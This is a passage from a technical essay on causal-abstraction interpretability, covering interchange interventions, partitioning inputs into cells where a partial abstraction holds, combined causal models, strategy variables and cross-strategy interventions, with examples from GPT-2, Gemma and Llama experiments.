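In step 3, a cell doesn't have to be a clique, but at least 98 per cent of the pairs in it must have an edge. For a set $C$ of inputs with $E(C)$ edges between them, the condition is

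$$\rho(C) \;=\; \frac{2\,E(C)}{|C|\,(|C|-1)} \;\ge\; 0.98$$

In the example with 1,000 inputs, where one swap in a hundred fails at random, swaps succeed in both directions for about 98 per cent of pairs. The whole set is therefore right at the threshold, whereas the clique test would keep less than a quarter of it.

To find a cell, the program runs a search from each of the ten inputs with the most edges. Each search repeatedly adds whichever input leaves the density highest, and stops when any further addition would push the density below 0.98. The program keeps the largest set it finds, removes it from the graph, and searches the rest for another, up to a number of cells that the experimenter chooses. The leftover inputs form the last cell.

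This search tends to use up the 2 per cent it is allowed. After collecting all the inputs that fit together perfectly, it keeps adding inputs that don't, as long as the density permits. Even if these extra inputs fail with every proper member, they can make up about 1 per cent of the cell. A few odd members are therefore expected and aren't evidence against the pattern in the rest.

The classifier in step 4 can use features that a person has labelled, such as the truth value of A, or features from inside the network. The internal features come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separately trained networks that rewrite a vector of activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. If the classifier works on new inputs, the division isn't an accident of the sample. If it works with labelled features, the subset on which the partial abstraction holds can also be described in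 words instead of listed input by input.

Building the graph takes most of the computation. A sample of $n$ inputs requires $n(n-1)$ swaps for each variable and each place. The 512 prompts in the entity-binding experiment below form 130,816 pairs, which require 261,632 swaps, and 10,000 prompts would require about 100 million. Once trained, the classifier can assign a new input to a cell with one ordinary run of the network, without any swaps.

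### A logic task with a missing variable

The simplest test of the method is the logic task mentioned earlier. A prompt contains five solved examples and then six tokens, t0 to t5. A is true if t2 and t4 differ, B is true if t0 and t5 differ, and C is true if t1 and t3 are the same. The correct answer is the truth value of (A and B) or C. (In the paper, A, B and C are o1, o2 and o3, "A and B" is o4 and the answer is o5.) The fine-tuned GPT-2 small answers with 99.7 per cent accuracy. The paper gives the number of training examples as 20,000 in the main text and 2,048 in the appendix.

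The starting hypothesis deliberately had no intermediate steps, and DAS searched for a single direction that holds the final answer. Swapping one direction at an early position can fail this test, unlike swapping the whole internal state. DAS found a nearly perfect alignment at the last position, where the model gives its answer, and another with an IIA of about 0.78 at position 77 in layer 7.

What would the IIA be if this direction held only C? The paper doesn't work this out, but the calculation is short. Let D stand for "A and B", and let A, B and C each be true with probability ½, independently of one another. After the swap, the network has D from the base and C from the source, while the hypothesis predicts the source's answer. If C is true on the source, both give "true". If C is false on the source, the network outputs the base's D and the hypothesis predicts the source's D, and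 these agree when D is true on both inputs (probability 1/16) or false on both (9/16). So

$$\mathrm{IIA} \;=\; \frac12 + \frac12\left(\frac{1}{16}+\frac{9}{16}\right) \;=\; 0.8125$$

This is close to the reported 0.78, and a slightly imperfect alignment could account for the gap.

The same assumption predicts the cells. Two inputs with the same value of D always swap successfully. If D differs, a swap succeeds only when C is true on the source, which is half the time. The inputs where D is false, three quarters of the total, thus form one clique, and the remaining quarter, where D is true, form another. The two observed cells match this division, with D false in one and true in the other, and IIA is high within each cell and low between them. Classifiers based on the truth values of A, B and C and classifiers based on SAE features both predicted the cell of new inputs, and the two kinds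 largely agreed with each other.

The graph should also contain a clique that the method doesn't show, made up of all inputs where C is true. These inputs all swap successfully with one another, whatever the value of D. They make up half of all inputs and overlap both cells. The method removes each cell from the graph before finding the next, so its cells never overlap, even where the hypothesis holds on overlapping subsets.

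The direction's position also supports the explanation. If every item in the prompt is one token, position 77 is the comma after t3. GPT-2 can compute C there because t1 and t3 have already appeared, but it can't yet compute A or B because t4 and t5 come later.

The hypothesis therefore lacked the variable D, and the researchers added it. DAS found D almost perfectly at position 81 in layer 7, and less well at position 78 in layer 5. They repeated the procedure at the layer 5 position and again found two cells, one of which contained only inputs where A is false. This suggested that A was the next missing variable. They report a high IIA within both cells, but a direction that held only A should succeed on only 75 per cent of swaps among inputs where A is true, because B still makes a difference there. The second division should therefore be less clean than the first.

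After these two rounds, the researchers had recovered the formula starting from the answer alone. They conclude that GPT-2 computes (A and B) or C rather than the equivalent (A or C) and (B or C). The nearly perfect alignment for "A and B" is good evidence for this, because the second formula never uses that value. Searches for "A or C" and "B or C" would strengthen the case, but the paper reports searches only for A, B, C, "A and B" and the answer.

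### Entity binding and the languages of cities

In the second experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements of the form "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered questions such as "Who filled the cup?" with over 98 per cent accuracy. The hypothesis was that the model uses the positional mechanism, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found to work best at the ends of a list. To test this, the researchers copied the whole internal state in layer 15 at the last token of the question. Only 24 per cent of all pairs had an edge.

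The largest cell consisted mainly of prompts about statements near the beginning or the end. A classifier that used only the statement's position selected prompts about the first three and the last of the ten statements. Among these prompts, the IIA was 90 per cent and the edge density 81 per cent. A classifier that used SAE features reached an IIA of 98 per cent and a density of 97 per cent. Density is lower than IIA because an edge requires two successful swaps, one in each direction. For the position classifier, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so failures in the two directions seem to have been roughly independent.

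The paper concludes from the better result with SAE features that the model's representations encode the difference between the cells. The result at least indicates that whether the positional mechanism works on a prompt depends on more than position in the list. However, IIA and density measure the quality of the selected set, not its size. A classifier can raise both by selecting fewer prompts, so the two classifiers are comparable only if they select about the same number.

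The third experiment started from a much worse alignment. Llama-3.1-8B completed sentences such as "People in Paris speak", and the researchers looked for a subspace that encodes a city's language and nothing else about the city. They used multi-task DAS, a variant of DAS that trains on two goals at once. Copying the subspace's value from San Francisco to Paris should make the model say that people in Paris speak English, but should not change what it says about the continent, country, time zone, latitude or longitude of Paris. The best subspace they found was in layer 14, and its IIA on new data was only 14.3 per cent.

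About 10 per cent of pairs had an edge. Bucketing first separated the English-speaking cities and then the Spanish-speaking ones, and each of these two cells had an IIA of about 98 per cent. Cities with other languages remained in a last cell with a very low IIA. A classifier based on SAE features reproduced the division with 90 per cent accuracy, but the features it used were only loosely related to the languages. The pattern was much clearer from the cities in each cell than from the descriptions of the features.

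The researchers conclude that the training isolated the subspace from other facts about a city only by collapsing the representation of language. The failed swaps between languages show that the subspace doesn't hold language in general. The 98 per cent success rate within a language is much weaker evidence, because a swap between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change the answer and would also succeed if the subspace had no effect. Under the rule from 2021, a cell with only English-speaking cities wouldn't count. The cells in the other two experiments don't have this problem, since C varies within the logic cells and the right person varies within the entity-binding cell.

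The method improves an existing hypothesis, so it needs a task, a high-level model and an alignment to start from. The researchers compare it to a structured search through programs rather than to automatic interpretation. Most of their hypotheses had a single variable. With several interacting variables, an edge requires every variable to pass in both directions, so small errors add up and large cells become harder to find.

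### A match on restricted inputs can name the wrong cause

Even a perfect match on $S$ doesn't guarantee that the high-level model describes what the network computes. For example, suppose a program takes two inputs, left and right, each of which is 0 or 1. It copies the left input into a register, outputs the register's content, and ignores the right input. In this example, the two inputs are always equal, so $S$ contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1).

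The high-level model has an input, an intermediate variable that copies the input, and an output that copies the intermediate variable. Suppose we align its input with the program's right-hand input and its intermediate variable with the register. The model and the program then give the same output on (0, 0) and (1, 1) without an intervention, and they still agree if we set the intermediate variable and the register both to 0 or both to 1. The high-level model therefore passes every test on $S$, although it implies that the right-hand input causes the output. On (1, 0), the model outputs 0 but the program outputs 1.

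People study the inside of a network to learn how it arrives at its outputs, often so that they can predict what it will do on new inputs. An abstraction that uses the wrong input doesn't help with either, even though the two descriptions are equivalent on (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Every explanation depends on assumptions about the inputs. For any finite set of tests, there is another program that passes all of them and behaves differently elsewhere, so testing only inputs in $S$ cannot rule out such a program. Explanations that hold on a narrow range of inputs can still be useful for describing typical behaviour, as long as they include the condition under which they hold. Here the condition is that left and right are equal, and the high-level model makes only correct predictions when this condition holds.

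This reply establishes what the abstraction predicts, but not which input the program uses. If the condition is stated, the experimenter knows to test inputs that violate it, because the two descriptions make different predictions there. In this case, changing only the right input and seeing that the output stays the same is enough to distinguish them.

The 50 additional inputs in the adder's largest clique show the same problem. On (6, 3, 6) the adder computes Y + Z, but "X + Y first" passes every swap with the other 549 inputs. If we change Z to 7, the adder stores 3 + 7 = 10, while X + Y is still 9. Copying the stored value into (1, 3, 5) gives 15, but "X + Y first" predicts 14.

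## High-level models that choose among algorithms

A partial abstraction describes the network only on a subset of inputs. To cover more inputs, one can combine several algorithms in a single high-level model that selects which algorithm to use for each input. Pîslar and colleagues call this a combined causal model.

### The combined causal model

Take causal models $H^1, \dots, H^k$ that share their inputs and output but have different intermediate variables, and divide the inputs into cells $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_k$, one for each model. The combined model contains the intermediate variables of all of them. If $V$ is an intermediate variable of $H^j$ with the rule $F_V$, its rule in the combined model is

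$$F^*_V \;=\; \begin{cases} F_V & \text{if the input is in } \Delta_j\\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A variable with the null value ∅ plays no part on the current input, so an input in $\Delta_j$ activates only the variables of $H^j$.

In the example that Pîslar and colleagues give, the model adds three numbers from 1 to 10 in an order that depends on the size of X:

$$P_{XY} = \begin{cases} X+Y & X\le 3\\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad P_{YZ} = \begin{cases} Y+Z & 3<X\le 6\\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad P_{XYZ} = \begin{cases} X+Y+Z & X>6\\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

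$$O \;=\; \begin{cases} P_{XY}+Z & X\le 3\\ X+P_{YZ} & 3<X\le 6\\ P_{XYZ} & X>6\end{cases}$$

The table shows one input from each cell.

| Input | P_XY | P_YZ | P_XYZ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 4) | 5 | null | null | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| (5, 3, 4) | null | 7 | null | 5 + 7 = 12 |
| (8, 3, 4) | null | null | 15 | 15 |

The partial sum depends only on Y and Z in the separate model "Y + Z first", but in the combined model it also depends on X, because X determines whether the partial sum has a value.

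The third cell assigns the 400 inputs with X above 6 to the trivial model, whose variable is P_XYZ and which passes at every layer. Pîslar and colleagues describe this cell as direct computation for large numbers, but the assignment doesn't specify how the network adds these inputs. The combined model's strength, the share of inputs assigned to a model other than the trivial one, is therefore 0.6. Raising it usually lowers accuracy.

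Each variable keeps the alignment that DAS found for its own model, so combining the models requires no further training. DAS learned these alignments from pairs across the whole set of inputs, including inputs later assigned to a different model. The definition does not specify which network state corresponds to a null value, which matters when a swap involves inputs from different cells.

### Assigning inputs to models

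In an experiment, nobody knows the cells in advance. Pîslar and colleagues build them with a greedy algorithm, which gives each model as many inputs as it can cover at a chosen IIA, λ:

1. For each model, run interchange interventions between every two inputs in both directions. Draw a graph with the inputs as nodes, and give each edge a weight of 1 if both swaps succeed, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does.
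2. For each model, rank the unassigned inputs by how well connected they are in its graph. Go down the list and keep each input that leaves the average edge weight of the set at λ or above.
3. Give the largest of these sets to its model as a cell, and remove its inputs from all the graphs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the remaining models until no inputs are left or no model can cover any more of them.
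5. Assign the leftover inputs to the trivial model.

This graph differs from the interchangeability graph because it gives half credit when only one direction succeeds. The average edge weight of a set $C$ is therefore the IIA over all pairs of different inputs in it:

$$\mathrm{IIA}(C) \;=\; \frac{2}{|C|\,(|C|-1)}\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq C} w_{ij}$$

If λ is 1, every edge in a cell must have a weight of 1, so the cell is a clique.

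The paper's worked example has eight inputs, two models and a λ of 0.4. The first model's graph has an average weight of only 8/28, or 0.29. The algorithm goes through the inputs in the order 1, 7, 4, 5, 3, 2, 8, 6 and keeps 1, 7, 4, 5 and 2, which together have an IIA of 0.45. The second model has no edges between the three remaining inputs, so they go to the trivial model. The combined model covers five of the eight inputs. (In one place Pîslar and colleagues write that a set should grow until its IIA would exceed λ, which reverses the rule, but their pseudocode and this example keep it at λ or above.)

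The algorithm works almost perfectly on the earlier adder that switches at X = 5. With λ = 1, "X + Y first" and "Y + Z first" each fit 550 of the 1,000 inputs. The algorithm assigns all 550 to whichever model it picks first and the remaining 450 to the other. Together they reach a strength of 1, compared with 0.55 for either alone. But the boundary is slightly wrong, because the first model's inputs include the 50 from the other cell on which X equals Z.

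Each model should receive only one cell. The written description implies this by referring to "remaining" models, but the pseudocode never removes a model from the list of candidates. If a model could receive several cells, a false hypothesis could cover every input. For example, suppose the tested place holds the complete sum. A swap agrees with "X + Y first" exactly when base and source have the same Z. That model could receive the 100 inputs with Z = 1, then the 100 with Z = 2, and so on, with an IIA of 1 in every cell.

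Even with one cell per model, a combination can't be weaker than its strongest member, because the first round picks the largest set that any single model can cover and later rounds can only add to it. The size of a combination's improvement over its members is therefore more informative than the fact that it improves on them.

### Adding three numbers

Pîslar and colleagues applied the algorithm to their GPT-2 adder at layer 7, one of the layers where only the trivial model fits all 1,000 inputs. They set λ to 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. At the high thresholds, "X + Y first" covered more inputs when combined with a model in which P holds only X or only Y. "Y + Z first" and "X + Z first" each improved when combined with the model for Z alone. The combination of all the models was the strongest overall. At λ = 0.8, single and combined models performed similarly. The paper plots these strengths but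 doesn't list their values.

If a subspace had no effect on the output, the model that places X there would still pass on all inputs with the same X, but at a λ of 1 these make up only 100 of the 1,000 inputs. The same limit applies to the partial sums, so two such subspaces could cover at most 20 per cent of the inputs by coincidence.

But the cells may reflect different amounts of progress at layer 7 rather than different algorithms. Each successful pair joins a partial sum with one of the numbers that go into it, as one would expect if GPT-2 always added the numbers in the same order but had got further by layer 7 on some inputs than on others.

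Pîslar and colleagues describe their cells in both ways. They present the example with three ranges of X as a network that uses different addition strategies. When they introduce the method, however, they describe the models as different points in a computation and argue that the network doesn't move between stages in sharp steps. The second description fits the successful pairs better, but the combination of all the models could still contain genuine switching between X + Y and Y + Z. Judging that requires knowing how many inputs went to each partial sum, and strength counts them all together.

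Following each input through the layers would help show whether GPT-2 adds in one order or two. If the inputs that match "X alone" at layer 7 match "X + Y first" at layer 8 or 9, GPT-2 is adding in one order at different speeds. If some inputs pass through X + Y and others through Y + Z, it is adding in two orders. Pîslar and colleagues divided the inputs only at layer 7, and they don't report a rule, such as "X is at most 3", for which inputs fall in which cell.

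### Boolean logic

The second experiment uses a task with two well-known solutions. Each prompt has the form

OP1( OP2(X) B OP3(Y) ) =

where X and Y are true or false, B is "and" or "or", and each OP either negates what follows or leaves it unchanged. That makes 64 possible inputs. Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it answered all of them correctly.

The direct solution computes X′ = OP2(X) and Y′ = OP3(Y), joins them into Q = X′ B Y′, and applies OP1 to Q. The alternative uses De Morgan's laws, by which "not (p and q)" equals "(not p) or (not q)". It first applies OP1 to each part, which gives V = OP1(X′) and W = OP1(Y′). It then joins V and W with B, swapping "and" and "or" if OP1 is a negation.

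For "not (not X and Y)" with X false and Y true, the direct solution computes X′ and Y′ as true, so Q is true and the answer is false. The alternative computes V and W as false and changes "and" to "or", which also gives false. When OP1 leaves its argument unchanged, V equals X′ and W equals Y′, so the two solutions have the same intermediate values. Only the 32 inputs on which OP1 negates can show which solution the network uses.

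Pîslar and colleagues built a separate single-variable model for each input and each intermediate result. At layer 10, where the models' scores begin to differ, each model covered at most about half of the inputs at an IIA of 1. Combining the model for X′ with the one for X or OP2 raised coverage to 75 per cent, and combining the models for OP2 and V raised it to 88 per cent, or 56 of the 64 inputs. At a λ of 0.8, all the models, single and combined, covered every input.

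A subspace with no effect on the output would produce percentages similar to these. Suppose the subspace aligned with X′ has no effect. A swap between two inputs with the same X′ still passes, because the right answer doesn't change, and X′ is true on 32 of the 64 inputs. The model therefore covers 50 per cent with an IIA of 1. Swaps in a second irrelevant subspace, aligned with X, pass on 16 of the other 32 inputs, which brings the total to 75 per cent. Geiger and colleagues' rule for cliques, which requires at least one swap to change the answer, would exclude both cells.

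The subspaces in GPT-2 seem to have some relevant effect. An irrelevant subspace would have an IIA of about 0.75 over all inputs, but every model in the experiment reached at least 0.8. The combination of OP2 and V also covers eight more inputs than two irrelevant subspaces would. Still, the gain from 50 to 75 per cent is weak evidence that GPT-2 treats the two cells differently.

The pairs also don't settle whether the network switches between the two solutions. X′ is the next step after X and OP2, and V is a later result that depends on OP2, so each pair could again reflect an earlier and a later stage of one algorithm. Evidence for switching would require one cell that matches Q and another that matches V, both among the inputs on which OP1 negates.

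### The choice as a variable of its own

In a combined causal model, the choice of algorithm is a condition inside the rules of the other variables. One can instead make it a strategy variable, S = g(input), where g is the rule that assigns inputs to algorithms. For the three ranges of X,

$$S = \begin{cases} 1 & X\le 3\\ 2 & 3<X\le 6\\ 3 & X>6\end{cases}\qquad P_{XY} = \begin{cases} X+Y & S=1\\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

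and the rules for P_YZ, P_XYZ and O likewise depend on the value of S where they previously depended on the range of X.

The two models give the same output on all 1,000 inputs and agree under any intervention on the partial sums. But in the combined model, an experimenter can change the order of addition only by changing X, which also changes one of the numbers being added. The other model has a separate variable, S, for the order, so the experimenter can change the order without changing X.

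Adding S therefore adds the claim that changing one place in the network can change the algorithm while X, Y and Z stay the same. That place must also come before the layers where the two algorithms diverge.

A network can match the combined model without meeting this condition. Suppose one group of neurons computes X + Y and shuts off when X is above 3, while another computes Y + Z and is active only when X is between 4 and 6. The combined model describes this network correctly, but each group has its own thresholds for X, and no single part of the network controls both groups. Removing the first group's threshold would make that group run on every input without affecting the second. A high-level model with S would therefore include a part that this network doesn't have.

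As with any probe, predicting the cell from the activations isn't enough to establish S, because the early layers still hold the whole input and a good classifier can compute g from it. *Bucketing the Good Apples* uses classifiers to predict an input's cell from SAE features, but this doesn't show whether the network uses that information to choose an algorithm.

The variable "A and B", which bucketing revealed in the logic task, isn't a strategy variable either, because it is an ordinary intermediate result in computing (A and B) or C. But one could look for S in the same way, by first finding what distinguishes the cells and then searching for a place in the network that represents it.

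### Context-specific independence

Researchers working on graphical models faced a similar choice in the 1990s. A Bayesian network is a graph whose nodes are random variables and whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values, where its parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it. The graph can express that one variable is independent of another given a third, but only if the independence holds for every value of the third.

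Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (1996), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, defined a form of independence that holds for some values only. Suppose a variable R has three parents, U, V and W, each true or false. The table for R then has eight rows. If V and W make no difference when U is true, then

$$P(R \mid U=\text{true},\, V,\, W) \;=\; P(R \mid U=\text{true})$$

The four rows where U is true are therefore identical, so the table needs at most five distributions. R may depend on V and W when U is false, but is independent of both in the context "U is true". In that context, the arrows from V and W to R represent no dependence, so one can delete them and apply the usual graph-based test of independence to the remaining graph.

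The combined causal model has the same structure but uses fixed rules instead of probabilities. When X is at most 3, the arrows from P_YZ and P_XYZ to the output have no effect. When X is between 4 and 6, the arrows from P_XY and P_XYZ to the output have no effect.

Boutilier and colleagues also showed how to represent the choice more clearly in the graph. They replace R with one variable for the value it would take if U were true, another for the value it would take if U were false, and a node that passes on one of the two, depending on U. They call this node a multiplexer and U its selecting parent. This can make the tables much smaller. Suppose R depends on U and four other true-or-false variables, two of which matter only when U is true and two only when U is false. The original table has 32 entries. The new graph needs two tables with four entries each and a fixed table with eight for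 the selection.

The selecting parent corresponds to S, but a multiplexer receives both candidate values and passes on one, whereas the combined causal model gives every unselected variable a null value. In a neural network these would be different mechanisms. An adder that works like a multiplexer would compute both X + Y and Y + Z on every input and need S only late in the computation, to select which result to use. The unused partial sum would still exist inside the network. An adder that works like the combined model would need S before the addition begins, to select an order, and would then compute only one partial sum.

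Similarity networks and multinets, which were earlier approaches to the same problem, used a separate Bayesian network for each context. Boutilier and colleagues kept a single network and gave its tables more structure. In causal abstraction, the corresponding choice is between a list of partial abstractions and one model that contains them all. The list doesn't describe how the neural network selects the right algorithm for an input.

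The work of Boutilier and colleagues also suggests a way to write down g. They represent tables as decision trees, which branch on one variable at a time, whereas the greedy algorithm returns lists of inputs. A tree needs only two tests for the three ranges of X. For other rules, the smallest tree can be exponentially larger than the shortest logical formula. The rule "X equals Z" is short in words, but a tree that can only compare each variable with fixed values needs a separate branch for each of the ten values of X. How simple a partition looks therefore depends partly on the language used to describe it.

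S depends on the same inputs that the algorithms process, which raises a further problem. *Causal discovery with endogenous context variables* (2024) deals with a similar case in climate data. Soil moisture can determine which variables affect each other, but rain also changes soil moisture, so analysing only data from dry periods can bias the conclusions. Interchange interventions avoid this selection bias because the experimenter sets the values directly, but restricting the inputs can still hide a difference, as it does for the adder when X always equals Z.

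### Has anyone located a strategy variable?

No published study appears to have located a strategy variable for two algorithms that compute the same function. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) come closest in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. They gave language models a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", and asked for the capital of France. Each prompt also told the model either to ignore the statement, which made "Paris" the correct answer, or to rely on it alone, which made "London" correct. After fine-tuning on 2,048 examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered most questions correctly under both instructions.

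The researchers then copied internal states between prompts that differed only in the instruction. Copying the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 at the last word was enough to reverse the answer. When this changed the answer to "London", "London" didn't become likely until after layer 24. The earlier layers seemed to hold the choice of source, and later layers seemed to use that choice to retrieve the answer.

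Minder and colleagues used a method based on DAS to find a single direction in layer 16 that carries this choice. They removed the instruction from the prompts and set the coordinate along this direction to 6 to make the model answer from the statement, or to −6 to make it answer from its own knowledge. The model gave the right answer under both settings for 83 per cent of the questions, compared with 95 per cent when the prompt contained the instruction. The same direction worked in the instruction-following model before the extra fine-tuning, where it reached 73 per cent and clearly outperformed written instructions. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

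This direction meets much of the requirement for S, since its location is known and changing it alters what later layers retrieve. But the two routes lead to different answers, so they don't compute the same function. The training prompts also stated the choice explicitly, whereas a network with a strategy variable would have to compute S from an ordinary input. Setting the value along this direction by hand shows that later layers respond to it, but not that the model uses it to choose when a prompt contains no instruction. To test that, one could swap only this value between prompts on which the model follows the statement and prompts on which it doesn't.

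The direction may also have a narrower role than a general switch between prompt and prior knowledge. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025) used the same procedure on a different task to try to make a model rely less on answers with high prior probability. Steering had a minimal effect, and changing the steering strength only lowered accuracy.

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make a broader claim in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They averaged the activations on questions that require reasoning, such as "(5 + 2) × 3", and on questions that require recall, such as one about the capital of the USA. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in each layer. Shifting the activations along this direction, towards reasoning on reasoning questions and towards recall on recall questions,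 improved the accuracy of four models. They chose the size of the shift on separate validation questions.

Hong and colleagues describe this direction as a mechanism for switching between reasoning and memory, but the two groups contain different questions, so the direction may encode the type of question. The representation is also graded. GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each question in one benchmark needs, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with the questions' positions along the direction in Llama 3 8B. Programming problems, which need both reasoning and recall, fell near the middle. A strategy variable could also have a graded representation, but Hong and colleagues didn't test a high-level model of either process. Better answers after steering therefore don't show that the model processed the same question with a different algorithm.

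Any such direction is found in a particular version of a model. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that one direction can separate reasoning questions from recall questions, but asks whether that direction stays the same after further training, which an analysis of a single version can't show. The same question would apply to a strategy variable, because further training could change where the model represents it or the rule g that sets it.

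## Interchange interventions between inputs that trigger different algorithms

Swaps between inputs that trigger the same algorithm test that algorithm only on its own inputs. A cross-strategy intervention is an interchange intervention whose base and source trigger different algorithms. It can show what a location in the network holds when the algorithm that normally uses it isn't running, and whether copying the source's state into the base run also switches that run to the source's algorithm.

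Suppose a network adds three numbers in one of two ways. If X is at most 3, it uses algorithm A, which computes P = X + Y and then P + Z. If X is larger, it uses algorithm B, which computes Q = Y + Z and then X + Q. The base (2, 5, 4) triggers A, so P is 7 and the output is 11. The source (8, 3, 7) triggers B, so Q is 10 and the output is 18. An experimenter now copies the state of the place aligned with P from the source to the base. The output depends on what that place holds under B and on how the later layers use it:

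| What the place holds on the source | What the later layers do with it | Output |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y = 11 | Add the base's Z | 15 |
| Y + Z = 10 | Add the base's Z, as if it were X + Y | 14 |
| Y + Z = 10 and the choice of B | Add the base's X | 12 |
| Nothing that transfers | Give the base's own answer | 11 |
| Zero | Add the base's Z | 4 |
| The complete sum, 18 | Output it | 18 |

An output of 15 means that the network computes X + Y even on inputs where it doesn't need that sum. An output of 14 means that both algorithms store their partial sum in the same place and that the later layers get the choice of algorithm from somewhere else. An output of 12 means that the intervention transferred both the partial sum and the choice of algorithm.

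A single swap can mislead, as before, so the experimenter should vary the numbers. If the base's Z is 9 instead of 4, the first four predictions become 20, 19, 12 and 16. Some pairs of base and source inputs can't distinguish some of the hypotheses. The hypotheses that predicted 15 and 14 give the same prediction whenever X and Z are equal on the source, and those that predicted 14 and 12 do so whenever X and Z are equal on the base.

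Running the swap in the other direction, with (8, 3, 7) as the base and (2, 5, 4) as the source, adds information. A network that always computes X + Y but ignores it under B should still output 18. If the two algorithms store their intermediate sums in the same place, the network should use the copied 7 as Y + Z and output 8 + 7 = 15. If the swap also copies the choice of A, the output should be 7 + 7 = 14.

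The output of 11 is the hardest to interpret. The later layers may have used another copy of the base's sum instead, or the copied state may have switched the network to B, which then computed Y + Z = 9 from the base's numbers and added 2.

### Why the output doesn't reveal the strategy variable

Suppose the network has a strategy variable S with the values A and B, and the experimenter copies only S from (8, 3, 7) to (2, 5, 4). The network now adds 5 and 4 first, then 2, and outputs 11, exactly as it would have done without the swap. Both algorithms compute the same function $f$, so for every base $b$ and source $s$

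$$H_{S\leftarrow s}(b) \;=\; f(b)$$

A place with no effect on the output therefore gets a perfect IIA for S. DAS can't find S from such swaps either, because any subspace that the later layers ignore already minimises the training loss. The result does rule out that the place holds X itself, and not just the choice that depends on X. If it did, the swap would carry over the 8 and the output would be 8 + 5 + 4 = 17.

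Whether changing S affects the output depends on when the experimenter changes it. If the change comes after the network has computed P but before it uses P, algorithm B has no Y + Z to use. If both algorithms store their intermediate results in the same place, the later layers would treat the stored 7 as Y + Z and output 2 + 7 = 9. A late change could therefore reveal S through a wrong answer, but only if that answer matches the predicted one, since damage to the network also causes errors.

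A joint intervention can reveal S without relying on timing. The experimenter first copies P from a second source, (3, 9, 7), which also triggers A. There P is 12, so the output on the base changes from 11 to 12 + 4 = 16. She then repeats the swap and also sets S to B, using the state from (8, 3, 7). If S really selects the algorithm, the network ignores P, computes Y + Z = 9 and outputs 11:

$$H_{P\leftarrow(3,9,7)}(2,5,4) = 16, \qquad H_{P\leftarrow(3,9,7),\;S\leftarrow(8,3,7)}(2,5,4) = 11$$

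If the place aligned with S has no effect, the output stays at 16. If A and B share a place for their partial sums, the 12 is still there when B runs, so the output is 2 + 12 = 14. These predictions assume that the experimenter changes S before the network computes the partial sum and holds P at 12 afterwards.

A return to 11 might only mean that swapping S broke the route from P to the output. The experimenter can rule this out by testing Q in the same way. If the network stores P and Q separately, copying Q = 10 from (8, 3, 7) should do nothing while A is running, but should change the output to 2 + 10 = 12 once S is set to B, which a broken route from P wouldn't do.

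| Intervention on (2, 5, 4) | S stays at A | S set to B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 11 |
| P set to 12 | 16 | 11 |
| Q set to 10 | 11 | 12 |

Setting S from another input that triggers A provides one more control, since it should leave the 16 unchanged.

The joint test is also much harder to pass by accident. If the base and the source of P both trigger A and the source of S triggers B, a place with no effect passes only when P has the same value on the base and on P's source. This happens for 9.1 per cent of pairs, so the IIA of a place with no effect falls from 1 to 0.09.

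### What happens when the source's variable is inactive

In a combined causal model, P is null whenever the input triggers B, as (8, 3, 7) does. Copying P from (8, 3, 7) to the base input (2, 5, 4) therefore changes the base's output rule to "null + 4". This is undefined, so the combined model makes no prediction for the swap, even though the swap could show what the network does with the location aligned with P when the input triggers B.

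The model does make predictions for other swaps. If the base triggers B, changing P should never change the output, because B's output rule doesn't use P. In the example, 300 of the 1,000 inputs trigger A and 700 trigger B, which gives a million ordered pairs of base and source. In 90,000 of these pairs, both inputs trigger A, and these are the only pairs where swapping P should follow "X + Y first". In another 210,000, the base triggers A and the source triggers B, and the model makes no prediction. In the remaining 700,000, the base triggers B, so the output shouldn't change.

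Pîslar and colleagues score each cell only on pairs within it, so for P they test only the 90,000 pairs. Their graphs also use swaps between cells, but those swaps test each original algorithm, not the combined model. On the pair above, "X + Y first" predicts 15, so DAS favours a place that holds X + Y on every input, including the inputs where the combined model treats P as inactive.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* reports low accuracy for swaps between cells in its logic task, but this result doesn't fill this gap. A true-or-false answer can be wrong in only one way, so we can't use a failed swap there to distinguish between possibilities like those in the first table.

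One way to close the gap is to let P equal X + Y on every input and use it only under A, which predicts 15. Another is to use a single variable R, as in the earlier one-variable description of a switching adder, but with S determining its meaning:

$$R = \begin{cases} X+Y & S=A\\ Y+Z & S=B\end{cases}\qquad O = \begin{cases} R+Z & S=A\\ X+R & S=B\end{cases}$$

This model predicts 14 if the experimenter copies R alone and 12 if she copies both R and S. It has no null values, so it predicts a result for every cross-strategy swap. Counting a null as zero would instead predict 4. These are different hypotheses about the network, even though they make the same prediction for every swap of an active partial sum within a cell.

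### States that the network never produces

In the example, S is B only when X is above 3. Setting S to B on (2, 5, 4) creates a combination that no input produces, and holding P at 12 while B runs creates another. The output might reflect how the network behaves in an impossible state rather than how it normally adds. Restricting the test to natural combinations wouldn't help, because X would then always determine S and the experimenter couldn't separate their effects.

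*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) described unusual internal states as a challenge for any intervention technique. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call a state divergent if it lies outside the range of states that the network produces on real inputs, and they show that even simple swaps can create such states. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. Some swap of this kind will leave the natural range unless the natural states fill a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

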